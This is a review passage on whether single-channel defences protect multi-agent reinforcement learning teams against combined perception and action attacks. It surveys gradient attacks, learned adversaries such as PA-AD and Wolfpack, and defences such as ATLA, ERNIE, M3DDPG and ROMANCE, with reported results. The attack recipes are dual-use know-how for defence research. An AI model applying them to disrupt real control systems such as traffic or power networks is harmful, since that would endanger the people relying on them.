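# Do single-channel defences protect multi-agent reinforcement learning against combined state and action attacks?

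## What does it mean to attack a team of learned policies through both perception and action?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Researchers have applied it to traffic signals, power networks, groups of drones and team video games. Each agent learns a policy, a rule that turns what the agent perceives into an action and is usually a neural network. An attacker can corrupt what the agent perceives, which is called a state attack, or alter the action after the agent has chosen it and before the environment receives it, which is called an action attack.

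Most defences train a team against attacks on either perception or action. It is much less clear whether such a defence still helps against a combined attack, in which an attacker targets both in the same time step.

### How a team learns

In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the environment gives it a reward and moves to a new state that depends on s and a. This loop repeats, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the standard formal goal of finding the policy with the highest expected return, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

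With several agents, the next state depends on all their actions together. If every agent observes the full state, the model is a Markov game. Real teams rarely do, so they are usually modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2024) describes it in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, each agent receives only its own local observation, all agents choose actions at the same time, and the team receives one shared reward. A single observation seldom reveals the state, so an agent generally does better to act on its history of past observations and actions. A false observation can stay in that history and affect decisions after the attack has stopped.

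Finding the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP is infeasible except in very small problems. Amato counts 2^(2^5), or about 4.3 billion, deterministic policies over five steps for a single agent with only two actions and two possible observations. Practitioners therefore settle for approximate policies, represented by neural networks, and centralise training to make learning easier. The critic receives the full state and every agent's action during training, but afterwards each agent acts alone on its own observations. Amato calls this centralised training for decentralised execution, and it is the most common arrangement in the field. The trained team does not need the critic to act, but an attacker who obtains a copy can use it to estimate which joint actions would hurt the team.

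### One time step under a combined attack

Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, wrote down the order of events for a Markov game as the groundwork for a joint attack of that name:

1. The environment is in the true state s.
2. The attacker adds a perturbation δs, and the agents receive s + δs.
3. The agents' policies, written together as μ, pick the joint action a' = μ(s + δs).
4. The attacker adds a second perturbation δa, and the environment receives a'' = a' + δa.
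5. The environment moves to its next state from the true s, under the executed action a''.

A state attack changes what a policy observes but not the world. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car with a faulty GPS reading. The reading doesn't move the car, but the car plans its route from the wrong location and may hit a wall. A state attack can therefore cause harm only through the policy's decisions, whereas an action attack changes the policy's output directly.

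*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) defines the same sequence for partially observed teams, with observations in place of states. It uses this setting for an attack that cuts off one part of a team from the rest. The definition explicitly gives the action attacker both the true state and the action that the misled policy has just picked, so this attacker can respond to the effect of the observation attack.

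Suppose three agents are chasing a prey, and one of them would normally push right with force 0.30. The attacker introduces a small error in the prey's apparent position, which lowers the force to 0.26. The attacker then shifts the action by the maximum allowed, 0.05, so the environment receives 0.21. An action attack alone could have lowered the force only to 0.25. The combined attack can move the action further because the 0.05 limit is measured from a', the action the agent chose on false information, rather than from the clean action. The chaser starts the next step slightly out of place, and the attacker perturbs it again. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding over an episode as a main difference from attacks on ordinary classifiers.

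Several related kinds of attack fall outside this question, including attacks on rewards or training data, which do their damage during training. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) flipped the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each training episode, and the resulting StarCraft teams won none of their test games. But as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out, the reward signal no longer affects the team's behaviour once training is over.

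Attacks on dynamics change how the world responds, for instance by making a robot heavier, while the agent still perceives the true state. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) proved that one common form of action attack is mathematically a special case of changed dynamics. This report still distinguishes the two, because an action attack alters the agent's chosen action and leaves the environment's rules unchanged.

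### How much the attacker may change

The problem would be trivial if an attacker could replace any observation with any other, so every study sets an attack budget. For continuous quantities, the budget limits the size of the change. Guo, Liu and Zhou let each number in an agent's observation change by at most 0.02 and each component of its action by at most 0.05. Other ways of measuring size lead to different attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) compared a limit on the change to each pixel of a video-game screen with a limit on the total change. The second limit let the attacker change a few pixels by a lot, and in Pong the most effective way to use it was to paint in a fake ball.

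Bounds on size don't work for discrete actions, such as a StarCraft unit's choice between moving north and attacking an enemy, because the options have no numerical distance between them. The attacker's budget is instead the probability of replacing an action. Tessler and colleagues defined two kinds of action attack for single robots. In one, the adversary's action replaces the robot's with probability α, which resembles an occasional sudden shove. In the other, the robot executes the blend (1 − α)a + αā, where a is its own action and ā is the adversary's, which resembles a constant push. Lee and colleagues limit their attack on StarCraft actions by replacement probability and their attack on observations by the number of inputs it blanks out.

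These units cannot be converted into one another. Nobody can say, for example, how many hundredths of observation error equal a 10% chance of losing control of an action. This makes it hard to compare combined attacks with single ones. A combined attacker given the full perception budget and the full action budget has a larger overall budget than either single attacker, and some of the extra damage will come from that alone.

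Budgets also depend on how many agents are attacked. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) attacked either every agent with a budget of 0.1 or one agent with a budget of 0.2. Guo, Liu and Zhou drew one, two or three victims at random at each time step. A single victim can be enough if the attacker controls it completely. In the 2022 StarCraft tests, Guo, Chen and colleagues turned one marine out of eleven into a "traitor" with a policy trained to make its own side lose. Two standard teams that had won every game fell to win rates of 6% and zero. The tests used only 32 games per setting, but the drops are so large that the sample size hardly matters.

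### What the attacker knows, and how it finds a perturbation

A white-box attacker has the policy network and its weights. A black-box attacker lacks these, so it may train a substitute policy on the same task and attack that, hoping the perturbation also works on the real target. Huang and colleagues found that it often does, but that attacks got weaker the less the attacker knew. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons: the substitute's gradients do not match how the target makes decisions, and the perturbations overfit the substitute. White-box tests are therefore harsher, and a team that survives only black-box attacks may do so because the attacker knew too little.

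Most white-box attacks rely on gradients. The attacker chooses a loss to raise, such as one that increases as the policy becomes less likely to pick the action it originally preferred, or as the critic's estimate of the team's expected return falls. The gradient of that loss with respect to the input gives the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the loss fastest.

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, uses this information once. It moves every input by the full allowance ε in whichever direction hurts:

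perturbed input = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method and explained why such tiny changes work. If a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of n inputs with average weight size m, then nudging each input by ε in its worst direction shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The effects of these nudges add up, whereas those of random noise mostly cancel out.

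The formula also suggests that results from video games may not carry over to small team tasks. Huang and colleagues' game-playing policies took in about 28,000 pixel values, and in many cases a change of 0.001 per pixel cut their scores by at least half. An agent in Guo, Liu and Zhou's three-agent chase has only 16 inputs, so their budget of 0.02 gives a shift of 0.32m, compared with roughly 28m for the pixels. The comparison is rough because networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, but it gives reason to expect modest losses in a small task.

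Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes a small step in the harmful direction, recomputing the gradient at each new point. If a step takes the perturbation outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar levels of damage. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

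PGD works on either channel. An action attack can apply it directly to the action, descending the critic's gradient. A state attack has to go through the policy. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a state attack that first selects target actions for the compromised agents, then uses PGD to search for observation errors, within budget, that bring the policies as close as possible to those actions.

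Mądry and colleagues' evidence comes from classifiers that make one decision at a time, whereas a policy makes a sequence of decisions. A PGD attack on a policy usually looks for the most harmful change at the current step. Guo, Liu and Zhou concede that a better attacker might pass up immediate damage to lure the team into a trap later. Some studies therefore train the attacker with reinforcement learning so that it can plan ahead. A defence that withstands PGD has passed a decent test, but it may still fail against an attacker that plans.

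### What would count as protection

The question is whether a single-channel defence protects a team when its perception and actions are attacked at once. A fair test compares two teams trained with the same algorithm on the same task, one with the defence and one without, under attacks with the same budgets, number of victims and attacker knowledge.

Whether a defence protects a team depends on the comparison used. One option is to check whether the defended team collects a higher return under attack than the undefended team. Li and colleagues similarly define robustness as the expected return during the perturbation. A second option is to compare how far each team's return falls from its own unattacked level. The strictest standard allows no meaningful loss at all, which requires deciding in advance how large a loss is meaningful.

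These readings can lead to different conclusions about the same experiment. In Guo, Liu and Zhou's three-agent chase, the undefended team scored 134.59 without an attack and 127.26 with all three agents under combined attack, a drop of 5.4%. A team trained with PAAD, a defence against corrupted perception, went from 140.36 to 130.69, a drop of 6.9%. PAAD protects on the first reading, because the defended team scored higher under attack, but fails on the second, because the attack reduced its score by more. It also fails on the third, unless a 7% loss counts as negligible. The gaps are small and single-episode scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of around 70, so these figures are more useful for showing how the readings differ than for ranking the teams.

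Comparing losses can also mislead, because a bad team has little to lose and may therefore look well defended. One undefended team in the six-agent version of the chase had barely learned the task. It scored 33.67 without an attack and lost only 0.5% with three victims, while a competent undefended team on the same task scored 311.55 and lost 4.8%.

Even the strictest reading can mislead. A three-agent team trained with ATLA, another perception defence, averaged 122.34 with no attack, which is less than the undefended team averaged under the combined attack. On these averages, the undefended team would have been the better choice even if ATLA had made its team completely immune.

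## How do defences against corrupted perception work?

Most defences against corrupted perception are meant to keep a policy's behaviour steady when its observations change slightly. Some penalise changes in behaviour during training. Others train the policy against an attacker without specifying how it should respond. Researchers developed both approaches for single agents in 2020 and 2021, then adapted them to teams with mixed success.

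### The state-adversarial model and its bound

The state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds an adversary ν to the single-agent loop. The attack budget is a set B(s) of permitted false observations around each true state s. The adversary picks ν(s) from that set, and the agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)).

If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the false observation, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Finding the best policy against an adversary that adapts to it is much harder. In a three-state example, the adversary always shows the agent the wrong state. The policy that would be best without an attack then earns no reward, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns some. Zhang and colleagues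 also proved that some of these problems have no policy that is best in every state, because doing well in one state means doing worse in another.

They could still limit the damage. Write V(s) for the policy's expected return from s without an attack and Ṽ(s) for its expected return under the worst state attack. Then, for every s,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where the maximum runs over all states s and all false observations ŝ in B(s). D is the total variation distance between two action distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The constant is α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R, where R is the largest possible reward in one step.

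With a typical discount factor of γ = 0.99, this constant, α, is about 19,800R, while the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200R. The bound is therefore informative only when the action distribution changes by less than about 1%. It is more useful as a guide to what training should reduce.

The penalty follows from the right-hand side. For each state in a training batch, an inner search looks for the false observation that shifts the policy most, and the update then reduces that shift while raising the return. For a policy that draws continuous actions from a bell curve, the shift is measured by the squared movement of the curve's centre relative to its width. For discrete actions, the penalty rises when a false observation brings another action close to overtaking the preferred one. The search cannot simply follow the gradient from s, because the shift and its gradient are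 both zero there, so Zhang and colleagues either added noise to the gradient steps or minimised a computable upper bound on the shift.

The 2020 tests used simulated robots trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The strongest of five attacks cut an undefended two-legged walker's average reward from 4,620 to 914. With the penalty, the walker scored 4,912 without an attack and 2,468 under the strongest one. A simulated humanoid trained with the penalty fell only from 6,624 to 6,074, while an undefended one fell from 5,271 to 884. Simply attacking the walker during half of its training steps, which is similar to how robust classifiers are trained, left it unable to walk.

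The bound covers only how much a false observation changes the policy's output. In a combined attack, the action attacker adds a further shift, as with the chaser's force, and the penalty does not reduce it. If an attacker replaces a discrete action 10% of the time, the added shift can reach 0.10 however smooth the policy is. A policy that ignored its observations would be immune to state attacks, but an action attacker could still push it off course. The penalty also does not train an agent to avoid places where a small push would do serious harm, such as the edge of a cliff.

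### Training against a learned attacker

Smoothness doesn't remove every weakness. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent crossing a grid with traps. The agent used a lookup table instead of a neural network, but an adversary that could misreport the agent's position by a single cell still drove it into a trap repeatedly. A controller that remembered past observations almost completely overcame the same adversary.

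Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), therefore trains the attacker and the agent in turn:

1. Hold the policy fixed. The attacker sees the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the algorithm clips to the budget.
2. The agent acts on the false observation. The attacker receives the negative of the agent's reward and updates its own network with PPO.
3. Hold the attacker fixed and train the agent on the observations the attacker produces.
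4. Repeat, so that each side keeps facing a newer version of the other.

Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each setting and reported the one with median robustness, measured by its lowest average reward across six types of attack. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the undefended agent scored −872 because the attacker made it walk backwards. ATLA alone scored 33, and ATLA with a memory network scored 716. The 2020 smoothness penalty alone scored 2,511, and ATLA with both memory and the penalty scored 3,765. On two other robots, ATLA without memory had lower average rewards than the penalty (976 against 1,076, and 2,213 against 2,908), although Zhang and colleagues write that it did better on both. Most of ATLA's advantage in these tests came from combining it with memory and the penalty.

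ATLA's attacker has to choose a value for every number in the observation, which becomes difficult when observations are large. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, divided this task into two parts. The PAAD defence in the three-agent chase is based on their method, PA-AD.

1. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the true state and chooses a harmful target action. For a policy that acts at random with certain probabilities, it chooses a direction in which to push those probabilities.
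2. An "actor" searches for the false observation, within budget, that brings the policy closest to the target. This is a gradient search and needs no training of its own.
3. The agent acts, and the director learns from the negative of the reward.

In a chase, the director might choose "turn left", and the actor would look for the error in the prey's apparent position that makes the chaser turn left. The director plans over many steps but picks from a small set of options. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, while its observations are whole images. The actor needs the policy's weights, which the defender has during training. Sun and colleagues used the PA-AD attacker in ATLA and called the resulting defence PA-ATLA. They also argue that state attacks and action attacks both amount to changing the policy, but they trained and tested only against state attacks.

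The table gives the average reward over 50 episodes under the most damaging of the paper's five attacks. The ATLA column shows the version with memory and the penalty.

| Robot | Undefended, no attack | Undefended | Smoothness penalty | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 160 | 856 | 1,232 | 1,529 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 804 | 1,042 | 1,224 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 2,512 | 2,576 | 3,840 |
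| Ant | 5,687 | −2,580 | −1,296 | 220 | 2,986 |

These results depend heavily on the attacks available at the time. On Ant, agents trained with the penalty averaged 3,412 under the strongest attack of 2020, 2,511 under ATLA's attacker and −1,296 under PA-AD. PA-ATLA looks best here, but nobody had yet built an attack specifically to beat it.

### Smoothing every agent in a team

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the smoothness penalty to teams with a method called ERNIE. For each agent, ERNIE runs several steps of gradient ascent to find the small observation error that most changes that agent's output. It then adds up these changes across agents, multiplies the sum by a weight λ and adds the result to the training loss.

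ERNIE differs from the earlier penalty mainly in how it computes the update. Training is already unstable when agents learn at the same time, and Bukharin and colleagues found that the ordinary penalty made this worse, apparently because a small change in the attack could require a large change in the policy. They therefore modelled training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's reply. In practice, the gradient includes a term for how the worst observation error would change if the policy's weights changed. This version outperformed the ordinary penalty in both traffic settings where they compared the two.

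They also proved that the loss of value is at most 2Lε/(1 − γ)² when rewards are no larger than 1. Here L is the policy's Lipschitz constant, the most its action probabilities can change per unit of change in the observation. This bound is about as loose as the one from 2020, and it also covers only observations.

ERNIE has a separate, optional term for altered actions, which penalises changes in the critic's estimate when a few agents' actions change. Bukharin and colleagues call this extension ERNIE-A and tested it on its own. What a result reported for "ERNIE" shows therefore depends on which term the team was trained with.

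ERNIE performed well in 2023 tests on observations, the channel it defends, but the tests were not very demanding. In one, four agents learned to control traffic lights without noise and then faced noisy observations. Over five training runs, ERNIE kept a steadier reward than the undefended algorithm. In four small games with moving particles, it matched or beat the undefended team at every noise level. Noise of this kind is a much weaker test than an attacker looking for the worst error. Researchers still often compare new methods with ERNIE, as in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

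### What changes with many agents

Small changes in each agent's behaviour can add up across a team. Suppose a false observation can move each agent's action distribution by at most 1%. With ten agents choosing independently, the distribution of their joint action can move by almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). A team can therefore be unsteady even when each agent's policy is smooth. The defender also doesn't know how many agents the attacker will target. Even an agent that isn't attacked may respond badly to a teammate's strange behaviour.

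*RoMFAC* (Zhou and Liu, 2022) extended the penalty to large groups in which each agent responds to the average action of its neighbours. Its penalty uses PGD to find the observation error that makes each agent least likely to repeat its preferred action. The paper also carried over the 2020 bound, with the same constant. The bound limits how much more an agent loses when an attacker adds it to a set of existing victims, so it doesn't directly limit the damage from attacking the whole team.

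Zhou and Liu tested RoMFAC in a simulated battle with 64 agents on each side, playing 50 games per setting. The undefended team won 66% of games without an attack, 24% with 16 agents under attack and none with 32 or more. The RoMFAC team won every game without an attack and 90% with all 64 agents under attack. Much of this seems to depend on how Zhou and Liu applied the penalty. They raised its weight gradually from zero, reset it and repeated the cycle three times. With only one cycle, the team won 26% of games with all 64 agents under attack. But three cycles also mean more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule. The fully trained team was also better at the game, as its perfect record without an attack shows.

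Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Robustness of QMIX against State-adversarial Attacks*, compared four ways of training on the same teams. QMIX is an algorithm in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and a mixing network combines these estimates into a value for the team. The mixing network ensures that a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's value. The four strategies were training under FGSM attacks, a smoothness penalty, ATLA and PA-AD. The tests used four small StarCraft maps and attacked every agent at every step. Averaging the win rates over the four maps gives:

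| Training | No attack | FGSM attack | ATLA attack | PA-AD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.5% | 1.3% | 61.3% | 0.5% |
| FGSM | 94.8% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 85.0% |
| Smoothness penalty | 83.0% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 84.0% |
| ATLA | 85.8% | 0.8% | 75.5% | 3.8% |
| PA-AD | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 95.5% |

ATLA, which had helped single robots, gave these teams almost no protection. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the size of the attacker's task, since one network had to produce perturbations for every agent at once. They also ran into exploding gradients while training it. The attack results support their explanation. Undefended teams still won 61% of their games against the ATLA attacker, so teams that trained with it had practised against a weak opponent. PA-AD avoids the problem because its director chooses actions instead of whole observations.

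Each setting had only 32 games, so the ten-point gap between PA-AD and FGSM training under the PA-AD attack is at best weak evidence of a real difference, although PA-AD training led on all four maps. ATLA's failure is far too large to be chance. The penalty's win rate without an attack was only 83% mostly because of one map, where the team won 34% of its games on clean observations and 97% under FGSM. That team seems to have lost its skill on accurate observations because it trained on attacked ones for so long.

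### Does a best team policy exist?

Training methods of this kind aim for a policy that does as well as possible against the worst attack, but it isn't obvious that such a policy exists for teams. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which every agent has its own adversary. Two agents can therefore receive conflicting versions of the same state, which cannot happen when there is only one agent.

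They checked three possible goals. As in the single-agent case, a policy that gives the best worst-case return from every state may not exist. A robust Nash equilibrium may not exist either. This is a set of policies for agents and adversaries from which none of them would gain by deviating alone, whatever the true state. Zhou and Liu had reached a similar negative result for their model. These solutions can fail to exist because an agent that receives the same observation in two states has to behave the same way in both, and the best response in one may be a mistake in the other.

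For the third, less strict goal, Han and colleagues maximise the average worst-case return, weighting each state by how likely the game is to start there. They proved that a policy achieving this always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Trade-offs between states make the stricter goals unachievable, but the weights determine how to resolve those trade-offs.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He et al., 2023) gave a more positive answer under an extra condition. As Han and colleagues describe it, an equilibrium exists if each adversary's mapping from true to false states is bijective, so that no two true states look the same. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) outlines the proof, which shows that the game is equivalent to a finite two-player zero-sum game in which players remember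 everything they have learned. The condition makes sense because a one-to-one mapping hides no information. But it severely restricts an attacker, who would often want to make a dangerous state look exactly like a safe one.

Han and colleagues' defence, RMA3C, gives every agent an adversary network and trains the agents and adversaries together for the third goal. In a task where three agents must cover three landmarks, a standard team averaged −389 without an attack and −538 under trained adversaries, while RMA3C averaged −401 under the same adversaries. These averages come from ten runs. But RMA3C had trained alongside those adversaries, and a new attacker trained against the finished policies might have found weaknesses they missed.

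### A defence from 2026

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) combines several of these ideas for robots that must reach their goals on a shared grid without colliding. Four agents share one policy network, and each observes only the five-by-five window around it. Sharing a network reduces the computation needed for training but gives every agent the same weaknesses.

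Ahmed's basic recipe, Adv-PPO, replaces some training observations with attacked ones and adds two penalties: the 2020 penalty and one for random shifts, which takes less compute. It then keeps the version of the policy that scores best under attack on separate validation maps. Unlike in ATLA, the attacks come from a frozen copy of the undefended policy. When the attacker changed with the defender, the policy soon stopped exploring and settled on nearly fixed choices. A second recipe, Adv-PPO+MACER, also adds random noise to each observation and trains the policy to prefer its usual action by a wide margin despite the noise.

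Without an attack, 95.8% of the undefended team's agents reached their goals, but only 2.5% did in the worst of 21 attack settings. Adv-PPO raised that worst result to 59.2%, and Adv-PPO+MACER raised it to 77.5%, with almost no loss on clean observations. The average over all 21 settings rose much less, from 73.3% to 92.4% with Adv-PPO and 94.8% with Adv-PPO+MACER.

The worst-case improvement probably overstates the protection. Ahmed reports that a single FGSM step with a budget of 0.20 reduced the undefended team's score to 2.5%. With the same budget, ten steps and five random starts, PGD only reduced it to 72.5%, although a longer search should normally do at least as much damage as one step. This may be because both attacks try to change an agent's preferred action, which doesn't necessarily stop it from reaching its goal. Adv-PPO+MACER scored 82.5% in the same PGD test, a gain of 10 points.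 At a budget of 0.30 the gain was larger, from 42.5% to 75.8%. Ahmed ran 30 episodes per setting (per random start for PGD) on an eight-by-eight grid and did not alter the agents' executed actions.

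## How do defences against corrupted actions work?

A policy cannot prevent an attacker from changing its action after it has been chosen, so defences against action attacks aim to limit the consequences. For example, an agent walking near a cliff can learn to keep further from the edge in case a step goes wrong, and a team can learn to compensate for a member that misbehaves. The main methods all train agents on corrupted actions, but they differ in whose actions they corrupt and by how much.

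### Two models of a faulty action

A common starting point is the pair of action attacks on single robots that Tessler and colleagues defined in 2019, replacement and blending. Under replacement, the executed action comes from a mixture of two policies:

π_mix(a|s) = (1 − α) · π(a|s) + α · π̄(a|s)

Here π is the agent's policy, π̄ is the adversary's and α is the chance that the adversary takes over. Blending instead mixes the two actions, with weight α on the adversary's. It can also represent a robot that is heavier than expected, because the extra mass acts like a force opposing its movements.

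Suppose forces run from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), a chaser chooses 0.30, and α is 0.1. If the adversary always chooses −1, blending gives a force of 0.9 × 0.30 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 at every step. Replacement gives 0.30 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The average force is 0.17 in both cases, but the occasional full-force push is much more dangerous next to a cliff. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one such push is above 99%.

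Tessler and colleagues proved that an agent always has an optimal deterministic policy in the replacement model, but may need to randomise in the blending model. Blending makes a predictable agent easier to counter because the effect of the adversary's action depends on what the agent does in the same step. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) builds on the replacement model and relates it to limits on total variation distance, which the 2020 bound for state attacks also uses.

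Tessler and colleagues turned both models into training methods for simulated robots with continuous actions. An agent network and an adversary network each propose an action, and the environment receives either one of the two actions or a blend of them, depending on the model. A critic learns the expected return of the pair. Training uses the critic's gradient to adjust the agent towards a higher return and the adversary towards a lower one. Tessler and colleagues chose α = 0.1 after trying values from 0.01 to 0.2 on Hopper, a one-legged robot.

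Tessler and colleagues tested both methods by replacing some of the robots' actions with random ones and by changing the robots' mass. Both methods beat the undefended algorithm on most robots, often even without any disturbance. But neither test used a trained attacker, so the results are weak evidence of protection against a real attack. In a pole-balancing task, the replacement method did worse than no defence at all. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not have suited the task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn it.

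### Expecting the worst from other agents

Tessler's methods prepare an agent for errors in its own action, whereas M3DDPG prepares it for errors in the other agents' actions. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced M3DDPG as an extension of MADDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions in which each agent has a critic that takes all the agents' actions as input. M3DDPG trains each agent to respond to the actions by others that would hurt it most, instead of the actions they actually take, as in MADDPG.

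Searching for those actions at every update would take too long, so M3DDPG approximates them with a single gradient step, much as FGSM does for observations:

perturbed a_j = a_j − η · g / ‖g‖

Here a_j is another agent's action, g is the gradient of agent i's critic with respect to that action, and η is the step size. An update for agent i works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of past experience from memory.
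2. Shift every other agent's action by one gradient step in the direction that lowers agent i's expected return. Leave agent i's own action alone.
3. Train the critic to predict the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, with the others' next actions shifted in the same way.
4. Train agent i's policy to raise the critic's estimate, given the shifted actions.

M3DDPG applies these shifts only in its calculations. While gathering experience, the agents take their normal actions with some exploration noise, so they don't practise recovering from the situations that corrupted actions would create. Tessler and colleagues tried a similar shortcut with a single agent. Leaving the adversary's actions out of the experience made little difference under blending, but removed the benefit under replacement. M3DDPG's small shifts are closer to blending, so the shortcut may do little harm.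 There is less reason to expect M3DDPG to protect against an attacker who takes over a teammate completely.

The training budget is the step size η. If it is zero, M3DDPG reduces to MADDPG. If it is too large, the single gradient step becomes a poor approximation and the agents may fail to learn. Li, Wu and colleagues chose among 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Bukharin and colleagues searched between 0.00001 and 0.01 for their own version, and Guo, Liu and Zhou used 0.001 in the altered version they tested in the predator-prey chase. Two teams of agents trained with "M3DDPG" may therefore have faced perturbations of very different sizes in training.

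The original tests used four games with moving particles, including a predator-prey game. Li, Wu and colleagues froze each trained team and trained a new opponent from scratch to minimise the team's reward. The M3DDPG teams kept a higher reward than the MADDPG teams in all four games. Training a new attacker against a frozen team is a demanding test, but this attacker controlled an opponent and none of the team's own members. Li, Wu and colleagues also concede that one gradient step finds only the worst actions close to the current ones, so an opponent with a drastically different strategy could still cause trouble.

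Later comparisons were less favourable to M3DDPG. *ROMAX* (2021), which introduces a rival method, scores each algorithm by adding its results from both sides of a game. M3DDPG beat MADDPG in one game (−1.533 against −2.187) and came slightly behind in another (−1.552 against −1.463). An agent that expects every teammate to act against it has little reason to rely on them, and *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) finds that the worst-case assumption can make agents too pessimistic when they need to cooperate.

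### Training against a changing set of attackers

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, worked with StarCraft units, whose actions are discrete. Their attacker can replace an agent's action up to K times per episode. It learns by reinforcement learning when to strike and which agent to hit, and forces the victim to take the action that the victim's own value network rates lowest. A penalty discourages the attacker from striking too readily, because it might otherwise use up its K attacks early in the episode.

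A team that trains against one attacker may learn to beat only that attacker. Yuan and colleagues therefore breed a varied set of them, a procedure they call evolutionary generation of attackers (EGA). Their defence, ROMANCE, trains the team against this set:

1. Pick several attackers from an archive, favouring those that do the most damage.
2. Train the team with QMIX while these attackers interfere.
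3. Hold the team fixed and train the attackers further, rewarding them both for damage and for differing from one another in when and whom they strike.
4. Add a new attacker to the archive if it behaves differently enough from the most similar one already there. Otherwise keep one of the two at random. Once the archive is full, discard the oldest.

The archive keeps some earlier attackers in use, which makes the team less likely to forget how to handle them.

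In ROMANCE, any agent can be the victim, and training attributes the results of the replaced action to the action the agent originally chose. This prepares agents for errors in their own actions as well as in their teammates'. In the examples Yuan and colleagues give, much of the protection comes from teammates. On one map, an attack draws a Marauder unit away from the fight. The undefended team continues its assault, while the ROMANCE team retreats and waits for the Marauder to rejoin it. When an attack stops the team's medic from healing, healthy units move forward to shield the injured ones.

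The tests covered six StarCraft maps, with budgets of four to eight altered actions and five training runs per method. They used EGA attackers evolved in separate runs. Averaged over the maps, the undefended team's win rate fell from 95% without an attack to 32% under EGA, while ROMANCE's fell from 96% to 83%. RAP, an earlier method that trains against a population of attackers without the archive or the reward for variety, won 70% of games under EGA. ROMANCE's advantage over RAP was statistically significant on four of the six maps.

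Some protection remained when the attacker had a larger budget than in training. On a map with five units per side, where the team had trained with K = 8, Yuan and colleagues varied the budget:

| Altered actions allowed | Undefended | RAP | ROMANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.2% | 81.7% | 89.9% |
| 8 (as in training) | 26.7% | 64.1% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 12.2% | 42.5% | 66.7% |
| 14 | 2.8% | 14.0% | 41.5% |

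The team had not faced these attackers before, but it had trained with others produced by the same procedure. The results therefore show that ROMANCE can handle new and more active attackers of the kind used in training.

### Attacking the agents that come to help

ROMANCE's attackers hit one agent at a time, and its teammates can learn to come to the rescue. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that exploits this response. It works in two stages, like wolves that go for one animal and then for those that defend it:

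1. A network trained on past games predicts how the game will unfold and estimates how much an attack would reduce the team's expected return at each of the next 20 steps. The attack is more likely to start when the expected loss is large.
2. The attacker picks an agent at random and forces it to take the action that most lowers the team's estimated value.
3. It calculates how the other agents' value estimates would shift in response and selects those whose preferences would change most. These are the likely helpers.
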